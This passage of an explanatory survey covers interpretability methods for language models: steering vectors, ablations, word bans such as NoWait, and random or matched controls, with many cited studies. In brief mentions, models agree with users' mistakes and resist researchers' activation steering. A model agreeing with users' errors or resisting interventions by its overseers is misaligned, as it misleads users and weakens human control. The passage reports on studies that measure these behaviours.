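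Gao and colleagues also changed the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The new symbols weakened the effect, but a vector that had favoured C tended to favour Z or 3, even when that option appeared in a different row. A vector that only made the token "C" more likely wouldn't do this. Gao and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that the model represents an abstract position in a list.

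Nearly all of the effect came from a small part of each vector. Gao and colleagues computed the directions in which a small change most affects the logits of the letters, and split each vector into a part along these directions and a remainder. The first part made up 15.4% of the squared length but kept 96.3% of the effect, while the remainder kept 1.0%. Their calculation includes the response of later layers, so it shows that the vectors acted on the choice of letter but does not show that they did so only through the direct path.

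When Gao and colleagues added the vectors halfway through the models, the vectors slightly favoured the meaning over the letter, but from 62.5% of the depth onwards they favoured the letter. Building the vectors from activations at the end of the scenario, before the prompt listed any options, reduced the effect on the letters by 98.3% but didn't make the vectors useful for meaning.

Some vectors had effects that followed the meaning of the answers more than the letters. When Gao and colleagues varied the letters, symbols and order together on NormBank, this was the case for Qwen2.5-7B, as it was on MNLI. On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether actions are bad, OK or good, the average effect across models followed the meaning more under all five new assignments. A gain on a multiple-choice test may therefore reflect either kind of effect, and researchers have to test which.

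Free-form answers provide another check. In two Llama 2 models, a published refusal vector greatly raised the score of the refusing option in a multiple-choice test but did not make the models refuse more often in open conversation. A sycophancy vector made free-form answers more sycophantic but did not raise the multiple-choice score.

Activation patching can fail in the same way as steering. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) copied the whole residual stream from one multiple-choice prompt into another and measured how often the model then gave the first prompt's answer. The model did so 75.3% of the time when both prompts used the original labels. When the receiving prompt used digits for its options, the rate fell to 7.3%, compared with 32% without any intervention. The copied activations probably carried the original label along with the choice.

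### Removing a false name

A September 2026 study used a word's own direction to restore true answers. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model, with questions that contain a falsehood, such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" They found 25 prompts where the model accepted the falsehood although the true name ranked among the top ten tokens in a readout of its late layers. They then removed the direction for the false name at every position in layers 19 to 29, and tried other directions for comparison:

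| Direction removed | Answers corrected, of 25 | Outputs changed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| False name | 11 | 22 |
| Random | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| True name | 0 | 12 |

Two people judged the answers for the false-name direction and the random direction without knowing which had been removed. Removing the false-name direction left 14 answers uncorrected, of which 5 partly improved, 6 stayed the same and 3 got worse. For the other two directions, an automatic search for the true name gave an upper limit on the number of corrections.

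Removing the direction for the true name never led the model to give that name. Nobody would expect it to, so this comparison tests only whether a similar amount of disturbance would be enough to produce it. Davide and Collovà consider the two disturbances comparable, but removing the false name changed almost twice as many outputs. The experiment shows that the choice of direction matters, but it is less clear that removing the false name revealed a true answer that the model had been suppressing.

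A simpler explanation is that the ablation made the false name hard to write. The direction came from a method that estimates how a change at one layer affects the final logits, but the plain unembedding direction worked about as well, restoring the true name in 12 cases compared with 13 on the automatic count. If u points exactly along w_t, then h·u = (w_t·h)/‖w_t‖ and w_t·u = ‖w_t‖, so the formula gives

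new logit = w_t·h − w_t·h = 0

Removing a word's unembedding direction resets its logit to zero at that point, and only the last two layers could raise it again. If the true name was the next most likely answer, the model would then output it. The model must still have had some access to the truth, but an ordinary penalty on the false name's logit might have produced the same correction.

A check on prompts that the model already answered correctly supports this reading. Removing the true name's direction made that name disappear from 99 of 116 answers, compared with 3 when a random direction was removed. The sentences otherwise stayed intact, as in "The Mona Lisa was painted by an Italian artist named Italian painter".

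But word choice may not fully explain the result. Davide and Collovà removed the direction at every position, including those in the question, so later positions may also have received less information about the false name. Lowering the name's logit by a matching amount, without changing the residual stream, would show whether this loss of information contributed.

They also tested a linear probe that distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy at layer 10. Removing the probe's direction changed only 3 of the 25 answers and corrected none. They conclude that information a probe can read need not control the model's output. That is a reasonable general warning, but they removed the direction in layers 19 to 29, where the probe's accuracy was only about 61%, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model uses the information at layer 10. Also, 18 of the 25 prompts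 assumed the falsehood in passing, so the corrections may not extend to other kinds of false claim.

### Effective vectors with no readable vocabulary

Many vectors change a model's behaviour without pointing towards any relevant words. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. Each vector is the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. Nadaf tested 12 tasks in six models and projected the vectors through the unembedding. Even for vectors that produced over 90% accuracy, the highest-scoring tokens were fragments such as "deo" and "aber".

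In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector for capitals at layer 4 gave the right capital 88% of the time. Nadaf also applied the unembedding to the unsteered model's intermediate activations, a technique called the logit lens. At the best layer, the right capital was among the top ten tokens only 5.6% of the time. The vector seems to have started a computation that later layers completed.

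A constant change to the logits is a poor explanation for this result, because the same vector has to produce "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy. The vector also doesn't point towards capitals, as it would if it worked by making all capitals more likely while the model's existing knowledge determined which one it produced.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, found that steering vectors with readable top tokens can work less well than those without. They trained vectors to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning in reasoning models. The vectors from early and middle layers worked well, although their vocabulary projections were close to those of random directions. From about layer 26 onwards, the top tokens included "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and the vectors worked less well. Cai and colleagues suggest that a fixed vector near the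 output pushes towards such words at every position, though they are useful only at some. Letting the strength vary from token to token improved the late vectors, which supports this explanation.

Other evidence suggests that readable vectors steer better. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the logit lens predicts which concepts researchers can steer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. The lens also predicts the best layer, though less consistently. The two sets of results may differ because a vector that makes a model mention a particular concept can succeed by promoting that concept's words, whereas a function vector has to produce a different answer for each input.

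A vector can change which words a model writes even if it isn't closely aligned with any token's unembedding vector. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) used a vector in Llama-3-8B to help detect machine-written text. The vector's highest cosine similarity with any token was 0.074. If the unembedding vectors pointed evenly in all directions, a random vector's highest similarity would be about 0.07, because it is the maximum over some 128,000 tokens. The *Steer-to-Detect* vector still changed the logits of formal words such as "subsequently" and "plethora", by different amounts in human and machine text. Its similarity to a token poorly predicted how that token's logit would change.

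An unreadable projection onto the vocabulary is good evidence that a vector doesn't change the output words directly, but it doesn't show what later layers do with the vector, as with the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found.

### Controls for effects on word choice

A matched logit bias tests whether a change in certain words' logits is enough to explain the result, whichever path produced it. The constant that Yuan and Vlachos used suits a fixed steering vector at a late layer. An ablation needs a bias that varies, because −(h·u)(w_t·u) depends on how active the direction is at each token. The invented team could run the intact and ablated models on the same text, measure the difference in the logits of "wait", "hmm" and their variants at each step, and add only that difference to the intact model's logits. (Banning the words altogether is a cruder version of this control.)

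The team would then have to count rechecks by reading the solutions, since the bias lowers the number of "wait"s by design. Suppose ablation reduces rechecks from 10 to 4 per solution. If the matched bias reduces them to 5, the effect on those few words explains most of the drop. If it reduces them only to 9, most of the drop comes from another effect of the ablation.

Researchers can also remove the relevant unembedding vectors from the direction before they intervene. For one token, with ŵ for its unembedding vector scaled to length one, the remaining direction is

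u_rest = u − (u·ŵ)ŵ

If u·ŵ = 0.8, subtracting the component of u along ŵ leaves a remainder of length 0.6, which researchers rescale to length one before ablating it. The new direction has no direct effect on that token's logit. For several tokens, researchers have to remove the whole space spanned by their vectors, because the vectors for words such as "wait" and "Wait" overlap. They can't do this for the entire vocabulary because it has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so nothing would be left.

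In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), steering a model towards analogies at high strength often made it repeat "Imagine" in a loop. Projecting the directions of the problem tokens out of the steering vector reduced this failure by 75% to 92% and preserved the steering effect. The preserved effect is better evidence that the vector mostly represents meaning than the fact the paper cites, which is that the vector became only 1% to 5% shorter. The change in length is weak evidence because, by Pythagoras's theorem, removing a component 31% as long as the whole vector shortens it by only 5%, and the small component in the NormBank vectors carried nearly all of their effect.

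Results also differ by layer. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tested vectors that make a model choose a different software tool. It split each vector into a part along the first token of the tool's name and a remainder. At the last layer, the remainder alone was much less effective than the full vector. If the remainder of a vector from an earlier layer works as well as the full vector, that is evidence against a direct push on the chosen tokens, but later layers may still turn the remainder into one.

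Re-encoding changes the words that express a behaviour but not the behaviour itself. In a multiple-choice test, researchers reassign the letters and keep the intervention fixed. For rechecking, they could instruct the model to mark each recheck with an arbitrary code such as "K7" instead of opening it with "wait". If ablating the feature makes the marked rechecks less common, its effect isn't limited to words like "wait". The model must follow the instruction reliably without the ablation, or the comparison will measure failures to use the code. When Gao and colleagues varied the letters, symbols and order, they similarly excluded models that couldn't use a new set of labels with at least 80% accuracy.

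Cross-Rule Transfer checks whether a vector damages answers that the model already gets right. Yuan and Vlachos treat a vector that passes as a general repair of the model's reasoning, but adding a constant bias to one answer's logit can pass too. Suppose the logit of "contradiction" is 1 below that of "entailment" on real contradictions and 5 below it on real entailments. The model already distinguishes the two cases, but it always answers "entailment". Adding 3 to the logit of "contradiction" puts it 2 above on the contradictions and 2 below on the entailments, so every answer is right. The bias changes the model's threshold but not its reasoning. A vector that passes the transfer test should therefore also outperform a matched logit bias before researchers conclude that it improves reasoning.

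Ablating the invented team's feature lowers the count of "wait", so the team should also test texts where the word has nothing to do with checking, such as a story about people at a bus stop. If the ablated model also uses "wait" less often there, the feature affects the word in general. The team would still need the matched bias to find out whether losing the word causes the drop in rechecking.

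## Banning words during generation

If removing a feature may do no more than remove a word, researchers can also remove the word deliberately and see what happens to the behaviour. They do this by lowering the logits of chosen tokens at every step, just before the program picks one. With S for the set of chosen tokens and z(t) for the logit of token t,

z'(t) = z(t) − λ if t is in S

z'(t) = z(t) otherwise

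A small λ makes these tokens less likely, and a very large one bans them. The other tokens then gain the lost probability in proportion to their original probabilities. If "wait" has a 50% chance, "so" 30% and "therefore" 20%, banning "wait" raises "so" to 60% and "therefore" to 40%.

Unlike an ablation, a ban doesn't change any activation at the step where it applies. It changes only the token that is written. Any effect on later reasoning must therefore come through the text, which the model reads as it continues.

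### What NoWait shows

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) used a ban called NoWait to test whether reasoning models need explicit self-reflection. They ran QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, 32 times on the AIME 2025 maths competition and listed 17 frequent words from its solutions. Some signal reflection, such as "wait", "hmm", "verify" and "alternatively", but others are everyday words such as "but", "now", "any" and "other". For each model, they found every token that contains a listed word as a substring, removed unreasonable matches by hand, and banned the rest.

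They tested three large models on three maths competitions, of which AMC 2023 is the easiest:

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

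Accuracy stayed about the same while the solutions became shorter. The small gains and losses mean little. An AIME competition has 30 problems, so with five runs of each, QwQ-32B's gain on AIME 2025 is two answers out of 150. A solution that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens also counted as wrong, so a ban could raise accuracy by shortening solutions, without improving the reasoning.

Other models lost more accuracy. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, which reasons about images, fell from 34.8% to 27.5% on one visual test. Three smaller Qwen3 models lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distillation, in which a model learns from another model's solutions. They suggest the smaller models may have learned to depend on the words in those solutions. But the distilled models had 4 to 14 billion parameters and the comparison model had 32 billion,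 so size could also explain the difference.

Wang and colleagues conclude that explicit self-reflection, as signalled by these words, isn't essential for advanced reasoning. Their results are evidence that large models can solve maths problems without the words, but not that they can do so without reflection. In one example, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false root and checked its solution in both original equations when the words were banned. Without the ban, it derived essentially the same algebra five times. Wang and colleagues themselves say that NoWait doesn't prevent self-reflection and suggest that it removes unnecessary repetitions.

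### How a ban can mislead

A substring rule catches unrelated words. "Know" contains "now", "many" contains "any" and "distribution" contains "but". Wang and colleagues give "Ohio", which contains "oh", as an example of a match they excluded from the ban, so the ban depends on their judgement about thousands of tokens. Banning exact matches can also remove words that a proof needs, as in "for any integer" or "the other root". The list also varies between papers. *ThinkBrake* (2025) used only eight words for its version of NoWait and left out "any", "now" and "other", so two results reported for NoWait may come from different bans.

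Synonyms cause the opposite problem, because the model can continue the behaviour with words that aren't on the list. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) suppressed "wait" where the model gave it a low probability, and found that other words could still introduce necessary reflections. Some models rarely use "wait" at all. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, describe a model trained on written-out reasoning that mostly opens reflections with "but" or "perhaps". Banning "wait" would barely affect that model, even if its answers depended on reflection.

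A ban can also stop the model from finishing a word. If a tokenizer splits "contributed" into "contri", "but" and "ed", a ban on "but" blocks the middle of the word. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, August 2026) shows how much this could reduce accuracy. The study blocked a model's most likely tokens, whatever they were, and made it continue with the next most likely one. On 100 primary-school maths problems, blocking the top two tokens mid-word reduced accuracy to between 0.01 and 0.05 in all four model families. When the study blocked them only at the start of words, Gemma-3-12B-it still reached 0.81.

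Kamijo and colleagues attribute the collapse to broken words, but part of it may have occurred simply because the model could not write the right digits. Their method identifies the start of a word by a marker on the token, and numerals can lack that marker, so mid-word blocking may have excluded them.

Blocking word starts can also lower accuracy. With only the top token blocked, Gemma-3-12B-it kept 90% of the answers it had got right, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept 48% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 16%. The Llama model often repeated a fragment until it reached the token limit. On programming tasks, almost every model scored zero because keywords such as "return" have no synonyms. A drop in accuracy after a ban may therefore come from blocking the model's most likely wording, even if the banned words have no special role in reasoning.

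Kamijo and colleagues measure the size of each forced change by its injected surprisal, in bits:

ΔS = log₂ p(preferred token) − log₂ p(token written instead)

If, before the ban, the model gave the banned token a 60% chance and its replacement a 15% chance, the replacement's log probability is 2 bits lower.

Changing one word can change all the text after it, and the model may reach a different solution a few hundred tokens later. Changing an unimportant word or rerunning the model with different random choices can have the same result. Comparing one solution generated under the ban with one generated without it is therefore weak evidence about the word's effect. Researchers need many solutions to each problem, and a control ban that disturbs the text by a similar amount.

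### The word and the behaviour come apart

"Wait" also has more than one function. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut off solutions at successive points and measured the probability that the model would give the right answer from there. In successful solutions, this probability usually jumped at some point. They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". A rethink tends to extend or revise the reasoning, while a recall tends to double-check an answer the model has already reached. These labels depend only on position, so a "wait" before the jump counts as a rethink even if the model then revises nothing.

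Banning "wait" removes both of its uses, rethinks and recalls. Losing rethinks might lower accuracy, while losing recalls might mostly shorten the output. Shorter output might also recover some accuracy by letting the model finish within the token limit. The score could therefore stay the same even if some uses of "wait" are helpful.

How often a word appears in correct and incorrect solutions doesn't show whether it helps. Hwang and colleagues found that in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, "Wait" had an average probability of 15.4% at the start of a paragraph in correct solutions and 25.8% in incorrect ones. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that models use more reflection words on more complex problems, so difficulty could cause both the words and the errors, even if the words don't lead to errors themselves.

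A model can also write the word while showing little of the behaviour. According to *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the reflection models write after reaching an answer is mostly shallow and rarely leads to substantial revision.

Conversely, models also often improve their reasoning without using "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning directly from base models that almost never wrote the word. Accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of the 18 models still used "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. Large gains therefore don't require the word, though these models may still reflect using other words.

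Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can reconsider an answer without writing anything. The model passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before it produces a token. On 260 multiple-choice questions, they read out its preferred answer after each of 30 passes. They counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three passes in a row, a different answer later led for at least three, and the model finished with the later one. The model backtracked in 32% of cases, and 52% of those switches were to the right answer.

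Changing the leading answer is a much looser criterion than rechecking a calculation. An ordinary transformer also can't repeat its layers before writing a token, so it may need to write out long checks. Still, the result shows that a network can switch from one answer to another without any word that marks the change.

Keyword counts miss any reflection that doesn't use one of the keywords. *ReflCtrl* (2025) steered two small reasoning models away from reflection and reports that reflective text fell by 75–85% and other text by 34–44%. But it classified each step by keywords, so it counted any check without a keyword as other text.

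### When a feature acts through a word

Writing "wait" may itself prompt a recheck, so a feature can cause rechecking by making the model write the word. The word then mediates the feature's effect on rechecking. Showing that a feature directly affects word choice therefore doesn't rule out that it also causes rechecking.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that the words a model writes can affect its later reasoning. After strong quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, a small reasoning model reached the right answer to 139 maths problems but then abandoned it. Lowering the logits of 50 hesitation words, such as "wait" and "maybe", reduced this number to 58. Because this intervention changed only the logits, it must have affected the later reasoning through the text. Raising the same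 logits made solutions up to 445% longer and lowered accuracy by up to 34%.

To test whether its own feature acts through a word, the invented team can combine the ablation with a ban. Suppose it runs the model on the same maths problems under four conditions and gets these accuracies:

| | "Wait" allowed | "Wait" banned |
|---|---|---|
| Feature intact | 80% | 70% |
| Feature ablated | 71% | 70% |

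Ablating the feature lowers the model's score by 9 points when the model can write "wait", but doesn't change it when the word is banned. This is the expected result if the feature helps only by making the model write "wait", because the ban already prevents that.

Now suppose the last cell is 60% instead:

| | "Wait" allowed | "Wait" banned |
|---|---|---|
| Feature intact | 80% | 70% |
| Feature ablated | 71% | 60% |

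Ablation now causes a drop of 9 points when the word is allowed and 10 when it is banned, so the feature's effect must come from something other than "wait". The feature might support checks that begin with other words, or the ablation might damage the model. A value between 60% and 70% would suggest that the word accounts for part of the effect.

The formula for redundant features gives the same comparison as a single number. The interaction is 10 − 9 − 10 = −9 in the first table and 20 − 9 − 10 = +1 in the second. With 500 problems per condition, the standard error of the interaction is about 4 points if the four sets of answers are treated as independent. The team would need about 2,000 problems per condition to reduce it to 2 points. Comparing the conditions problem by problem may also reduce the error, because some problems are easy or hard in all four.

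The results in the first table have other explanations. The feature could detect "wait" and start the check, instead of producing the word. If the word were banned, the feature would have nothing to detect, so ablating it as well wouldn't reduce accuracy further. Alternatively, the model may be able to solve 70% of the problems without rechecking. Two interventions that stop rechecking in unrelated ways would then each reduce accuracy to about 70%, and combining them couldn't reduce it much further.

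The design also depends on the ban having an effect. The NoWait results suggest that banning "wait" doesn't change accuracy for some large models. If accuracy is 80% with or without the word, and ablation reduces it to 71% in both cases, the feature's effect on accuracy doesn't depend on that particular word. It may still depend on words that replace "wait", so the team should count actual rechecks as well as correct answers, and repeat the experiment with a ban that includes synonyms.

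### Forcing the word back in

A rescue test can distinguish a feature that produces "wait" from one that responds to it. The team takes solutions by the intact model, introduces an arithmetic error into each, and cuts the text off shortly after the error. It then ablates the feature and lets the model continue, either freely or after inserting "Wait". Suppose the models find the error in these shares of the texts:

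| Continuation | Producer of the word | Detector of the word |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model, "Wait" inserted | 60% | 60% |
| Ablated model, nothing inserted | 20% | 20% |
| Ablated model, "Wait" inserted | 58% | 23% |
| Ablated model, "Next" inserted | 21% | 20% |

If the feature's role is to produce "Wait", the model doesn't need the feature once the word is inserted. If the feature detects the word or takes part in the check, the model can't use the inserted word properly when the feature is ablated. Inserting "Next" instead tests whether any interruption would have helped. Researchers should measure whether the model corrects the error, because after an inserted "Wait" it may imitate the style of a check without finding anything.

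The test works best where the intact model would probably have written the word. Lotfi and colleagues found, by raising logits, that too many hesitation words can make reasoning worse, so inserting "Wait" everywhere could hide a real rescue.

### Fixed text and free generation

The rescue test starts both models from the same text. In free generation, the intact and ablated models soon write different solutions. A difference in the tenth paragraph then reflects both the ablation's effect at that point and all the earlier differences between the two texts. A fixed-text comparison avoids this by giving both models the same finished text and comparing their next-token probabilities at each position.

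Lotfi and colleagues used this method to compare a compressed model with the original. The tokens with the largest average differences included "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", while mathematical and formatting tokens differed least. If the hypothetical team finds that ablation lowers the probability of "wait" from 30% to 8% on identical text, an earlier change in wording can't have caused the drop. But the comparison can't show whether the ablated model would have rechecked its work, because the text that follows is already fixed.

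Kou and colleagues combine the two approaches. They give a model a few correct steps, or the same steps with one arithmetic error, let it continue freely for two sentences, and record whether it writes a revision word such as "wait". In OLMo-3 7B, an open model, "wait" followed 47.1% of the texts with an error and 19.9% of those without one. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The word carries some information about errors, but the trained model also wrote it after a quarter of the correct texts.

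The invented team could run this test with its feature intact and with it ablated, recording corrections instead of words. It would also need to check whoever judges the corrections. Kou and colleagues compared language-model judges with human experts on 60 sentences from before and after the same training. The rate of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% according to the experts' labels, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% according to one judge's. A second judge agreed with the experts about the direction.

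### Control lists and shuffled scores

The effect of banning reflection words should be compared with the effect of banning other words. Lotfi and colleagues applied the same penalty to four lists of 50 tokens. Penalising hesitation words shortened solutions by 12–23% on average without reducing accuracy, while penalising random tokens had almost no effect. Penalising the tokens least affected by compression, which were mostly mathematical, made solutions up to 41% longer and reduced accuracy by up to 9.5%.

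The random list is a weak control because a model would rarely write most tokens in a large vocabulary anyway, so penalising them seldom changes the text. A better control list contains unrelated words that the model uses about as often as the banned ones, and in similar positions. The two bans should also inject similar amounts of surprisal. If the ban on "wait" and related words forces a change at 2% of tokens and adds 1.5 bits of surprisal on average, the control ban should do about the same.

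Comparing bans on two lists of words is hard to interpret if the model uses the words on one list much more often. Hwang and colleagues suppressed either words associated with correct solutions or words associated with incorrect ones, and averaged accuracy over three tests. In the distilled 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, suppressing the first list, which includes "Therefore" and "Let", reduced accuracy from 81.0% to 80.2%. Suppressing the second, which includes "Wait" and "But", reduced it to 77.3%. This model starts paragraphs with "Wait" much more often than with "Therefore", so the second ban probably changed far more of the text. For QwQ-32B, the second list included "The" and "In" but not "Wait", and suppressing it still reduced accuracy by 4.6 points. The loss of such common words could explain that drop even if reflection played no role.

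A synonym list tests whether the behaviour has moved to other words. Suppose the invented team counts 10 rechecks per solution without a ban, 9 when it bans "wait", and 4 when it also bans "hmm", "actually", "let me check" and similar openings. The first ban alone would suggest that rechecking hardly depends on its opening words. The broader ban suggests that it does, provided a matched list of unrelated words leaves the count near 10. (Banning a phrase requires blocking its last token only when the earlier ones precede it, or the ban will also remove "let" from ordinary algebra.)

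Shuffling token scores provides a control for interventions that change many logits by different amounts. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) scored each token by how typical it is of a style, such as elementary English or polite requests. At each step they took the model's 100 most likely tokens and raised the logits of the half with the highest scores. They then repeated the experiment with the scores shuffled among the tokens. About as many tokens received the same boost, but their scores were now unrelated to the style. The share of texts in the intended style fell by 25 to 46 points. Using the scores for a different style reduced it by up to 82 points.

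These results concern style, not reasoning, but the control would also work for the matched logit bias that the invented team uses to imitate its ablation. The team could shuffle the bias values among tokens that the model uses about equally often. If the shuffled bias reduces rechecking as much as the original, the reduction comes from disturbing the model's wording in general. If only the original bias reduces rechecking, the effect depends on which words the ablation suppresses.

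## Random and matched controls, and how the effect is measured

An ablation disturbs the model whatever the removed feature does, just as a ban disturbs the text whichever words it covers. To estimate how much of a change in behaviour comes from the disturbance alone, researchers remove other components that resemble the tested one but have no known link to the behaviour. They do this many times, and the effects form a control distribution. With B control ablations, k of which change the behaviour at least as much as the tested one,

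p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Suppose the team ablates 999 other features, one at a time, and 19 of them lower the rate of "wait" by nine or more per 1,000 words. Then p = 20/1,000 = 0.02. This p-value depends heavily on which features the team draws from. If most of the 999 are never active in maths solutions, ablating those features changes nothing, and almost any active feature would pass the test.

### Random heads and heads from the same layers

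Huang built two control distributions for attention heads. GPT-2 small read four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to produce the fourth. Using the corrected ablation code, Huang removed each of the 144 heads in turn and recorded how far the log probability of the right word fell. The five heads with the largest effects on 100 sequences became the candidates, and Huang then measured their effects on 100 new ones:

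| Heads removed, one at a time | Average fall in log probability | Middle 90% of control draws |
|---|---|---|
| Five candidates | 0.412 | |
| Five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Five other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

The effect is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A fall of 0.412 nats in a word's log-probability cuts its probability by about a third, since e^−0.412 ≈ 0.66. None of the 1,000 draws from each control distribution had an effect as large as the candidates', so p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001, in both comparisons.

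Four of the five candidates are in the first two layers, where ablating any head might do more damage because more layers depend on its output. The layer-matched control accounts for this by ablating a different head from the same layer in place of each candidate. These heads had a larger average effect than random heads from anywhere in the model, but only an eighth of the candidates' effect.

### Equal length is not equal disturbance

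For a direction, the usual control is a random direction of the same length. In a space with many dimensions, however, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given vector. For a residual stream vector h with d entries and a random unit vector u,

average of (h·u)² / ‖h‖² = 1/d

With d = 4,096, ablating the random direction u typically removes a piece of h about 1/64 (1.6%) as long as h. If the tested direction has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with h, ablating it removes a piece 20% as long as h, which is nearly 13 times as much, even though both directions have length one.

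*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) compared a direction learned from annotated scores with 500 random directions in five sets of activations. The learned direction accounted for 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance, and the random directions for 0.049% to 0.259% on average. Removing the learned direction therefore took away at least six times as much variance in every set as removing an average random one.

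Jalal-Kamali's ablation also used a random direction as its control. When Llama-3.3-70B receives a mildly objectionable request, it sometimes asks a clarifying question instead of answering. Jalal-Kamali fitted a direction for this behaviour on 50 prompts and ablated it on another 50, then swapped the two halves:

| Direction removed | Clarifying questions, first test | Clarifying questions, second test |
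|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Fitted direction | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Random direction | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

In the first test, removing the fitted direction turned 14 clarifying questions into other responses and did the reverse in 2 cases. If both kinds of change were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 2 × (1 + 16 + 120)/2¹⁶ = 0.004. In the second test, all 18 changes went the same way.

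The random ablation changed the wording of 42 responses in the first test and 44 in the second, which Jalal-Kamali takes as a sign that the control was a real intervention. It was, but the changed wording doesn't show that it was as disruptive as removing the fitted direction. The model always wrote its most likely token, so a tiny change could reverse a near tie between two tokens and alter all the text that followed. This model's residual stream has 8,192 entries, so the component removed along a random direction is typically only about 1% of the vector's length at each point. A direction learned from an unrelated contrast, such as formal and informal requests, would have been a stricter control.

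When researchers steer, the vectors they add can have exactly the same length, but later layers may still be more sensitive to some than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match vectors by their effect on unrelated text. They steer the model on neutral prompts and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its normal and steered next-token probabilities. For a unit vector v and a small strength α,

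KL ≈ ½ α² vᵀFv

where F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction. If vᵀFv is 100 times smaller for a random vector than for the tested one, the random vector needs ten times the strength to disturb neutral text equally. A push that strong may take the activations outside their normal range, so this kind of matching has a cost too.

Luo and colleagues applied the method to a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes. It shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 logits. They compared it with three families of 320 control vectors, all with about the same effect on neutral text:

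| Control vectors | Spread of cosine similarity with the tested vector (standard deviation) | Effect that 5% of controls exceed | Controls that beat the tested vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random in all dimensions | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random within the eight main directions of variation | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 |
| Rebuilt from the same examples with labels swapped at random | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 |

Although the fully random vectors were nearly perpendicular to the tested vector, they had 26.5% of its effect on average. A disturbance of this size evidently shifts the measure in the desired direction by itself.

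Researchers build the vectors with swapped labels from the same data and in the same way as the tested vector, but swapping labels doesn't always destroy the original direction. Suppose every pair of examples differs by exactly (1, 0). Swapping the labels of some pairs changes the sign of their differences, but the average is still a multiple of (1, 0). Unless that average is zero, rescaling it gives the original direction or its opposite. The four controls that beat the tested vector had cosine similarities with it of 0.80 to 0.93, so they were close to copies of it. An average over such controls can also mislead, because vectors close to the original and vectors close to its opposite partly cancel.

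Vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the tested vector had 73% of its effect. A larger effect than random directions is therefore good evidence that a vector shares something with whatever drives the behaviour, but weak evidence that this exact vector is the model's own representation of the concept. The figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues also built the similar vectors differently from the random ones.

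A random direction can change the behaviour considerably. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards and away from a category labelled "social". At the two highest strengths reported, a random direction lowered the rate of this category by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The learned direction still raised it by 24 and 34 points relative to the random one, so the main result held. But a single random direction can't show how much such effects vary between directions.

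### Matching features on size and activity

Random SAE features are an even weaker control than random directions because most features are inactive on most tokens. Choosing only active features helps, but their contributions can still differ greatly in size. To correct for this, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features to the control set until their combined contribution vector is about as long as that of the tested features.

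Suppose three tested features together contribute a vector of length 10, while each control feature contributes a vector of length 2. If the control vectors are perpendicular, n of them have a combined length of 2√n, so the control needs 25 features to reach length 10. This control matches the size of the change but not the number of features. Researchers who worry about both can run one control matched on size and another matched on number.

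Another option is to match control features on how often and how strongly they are active. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) did this when studying how Llama-3.3-70B sometimes corrects itself while researchers are steering it, a behaviour close to the invented team's. Ablating 26 features associated with self-correction lowered its rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random sets of 26 features, matched on frequency and average activation, gave a rate of 4.2%. The two kinds of ablation had similar effects on the quality of the model's first attempt, which is some evidence that they disturbed the model about equally.

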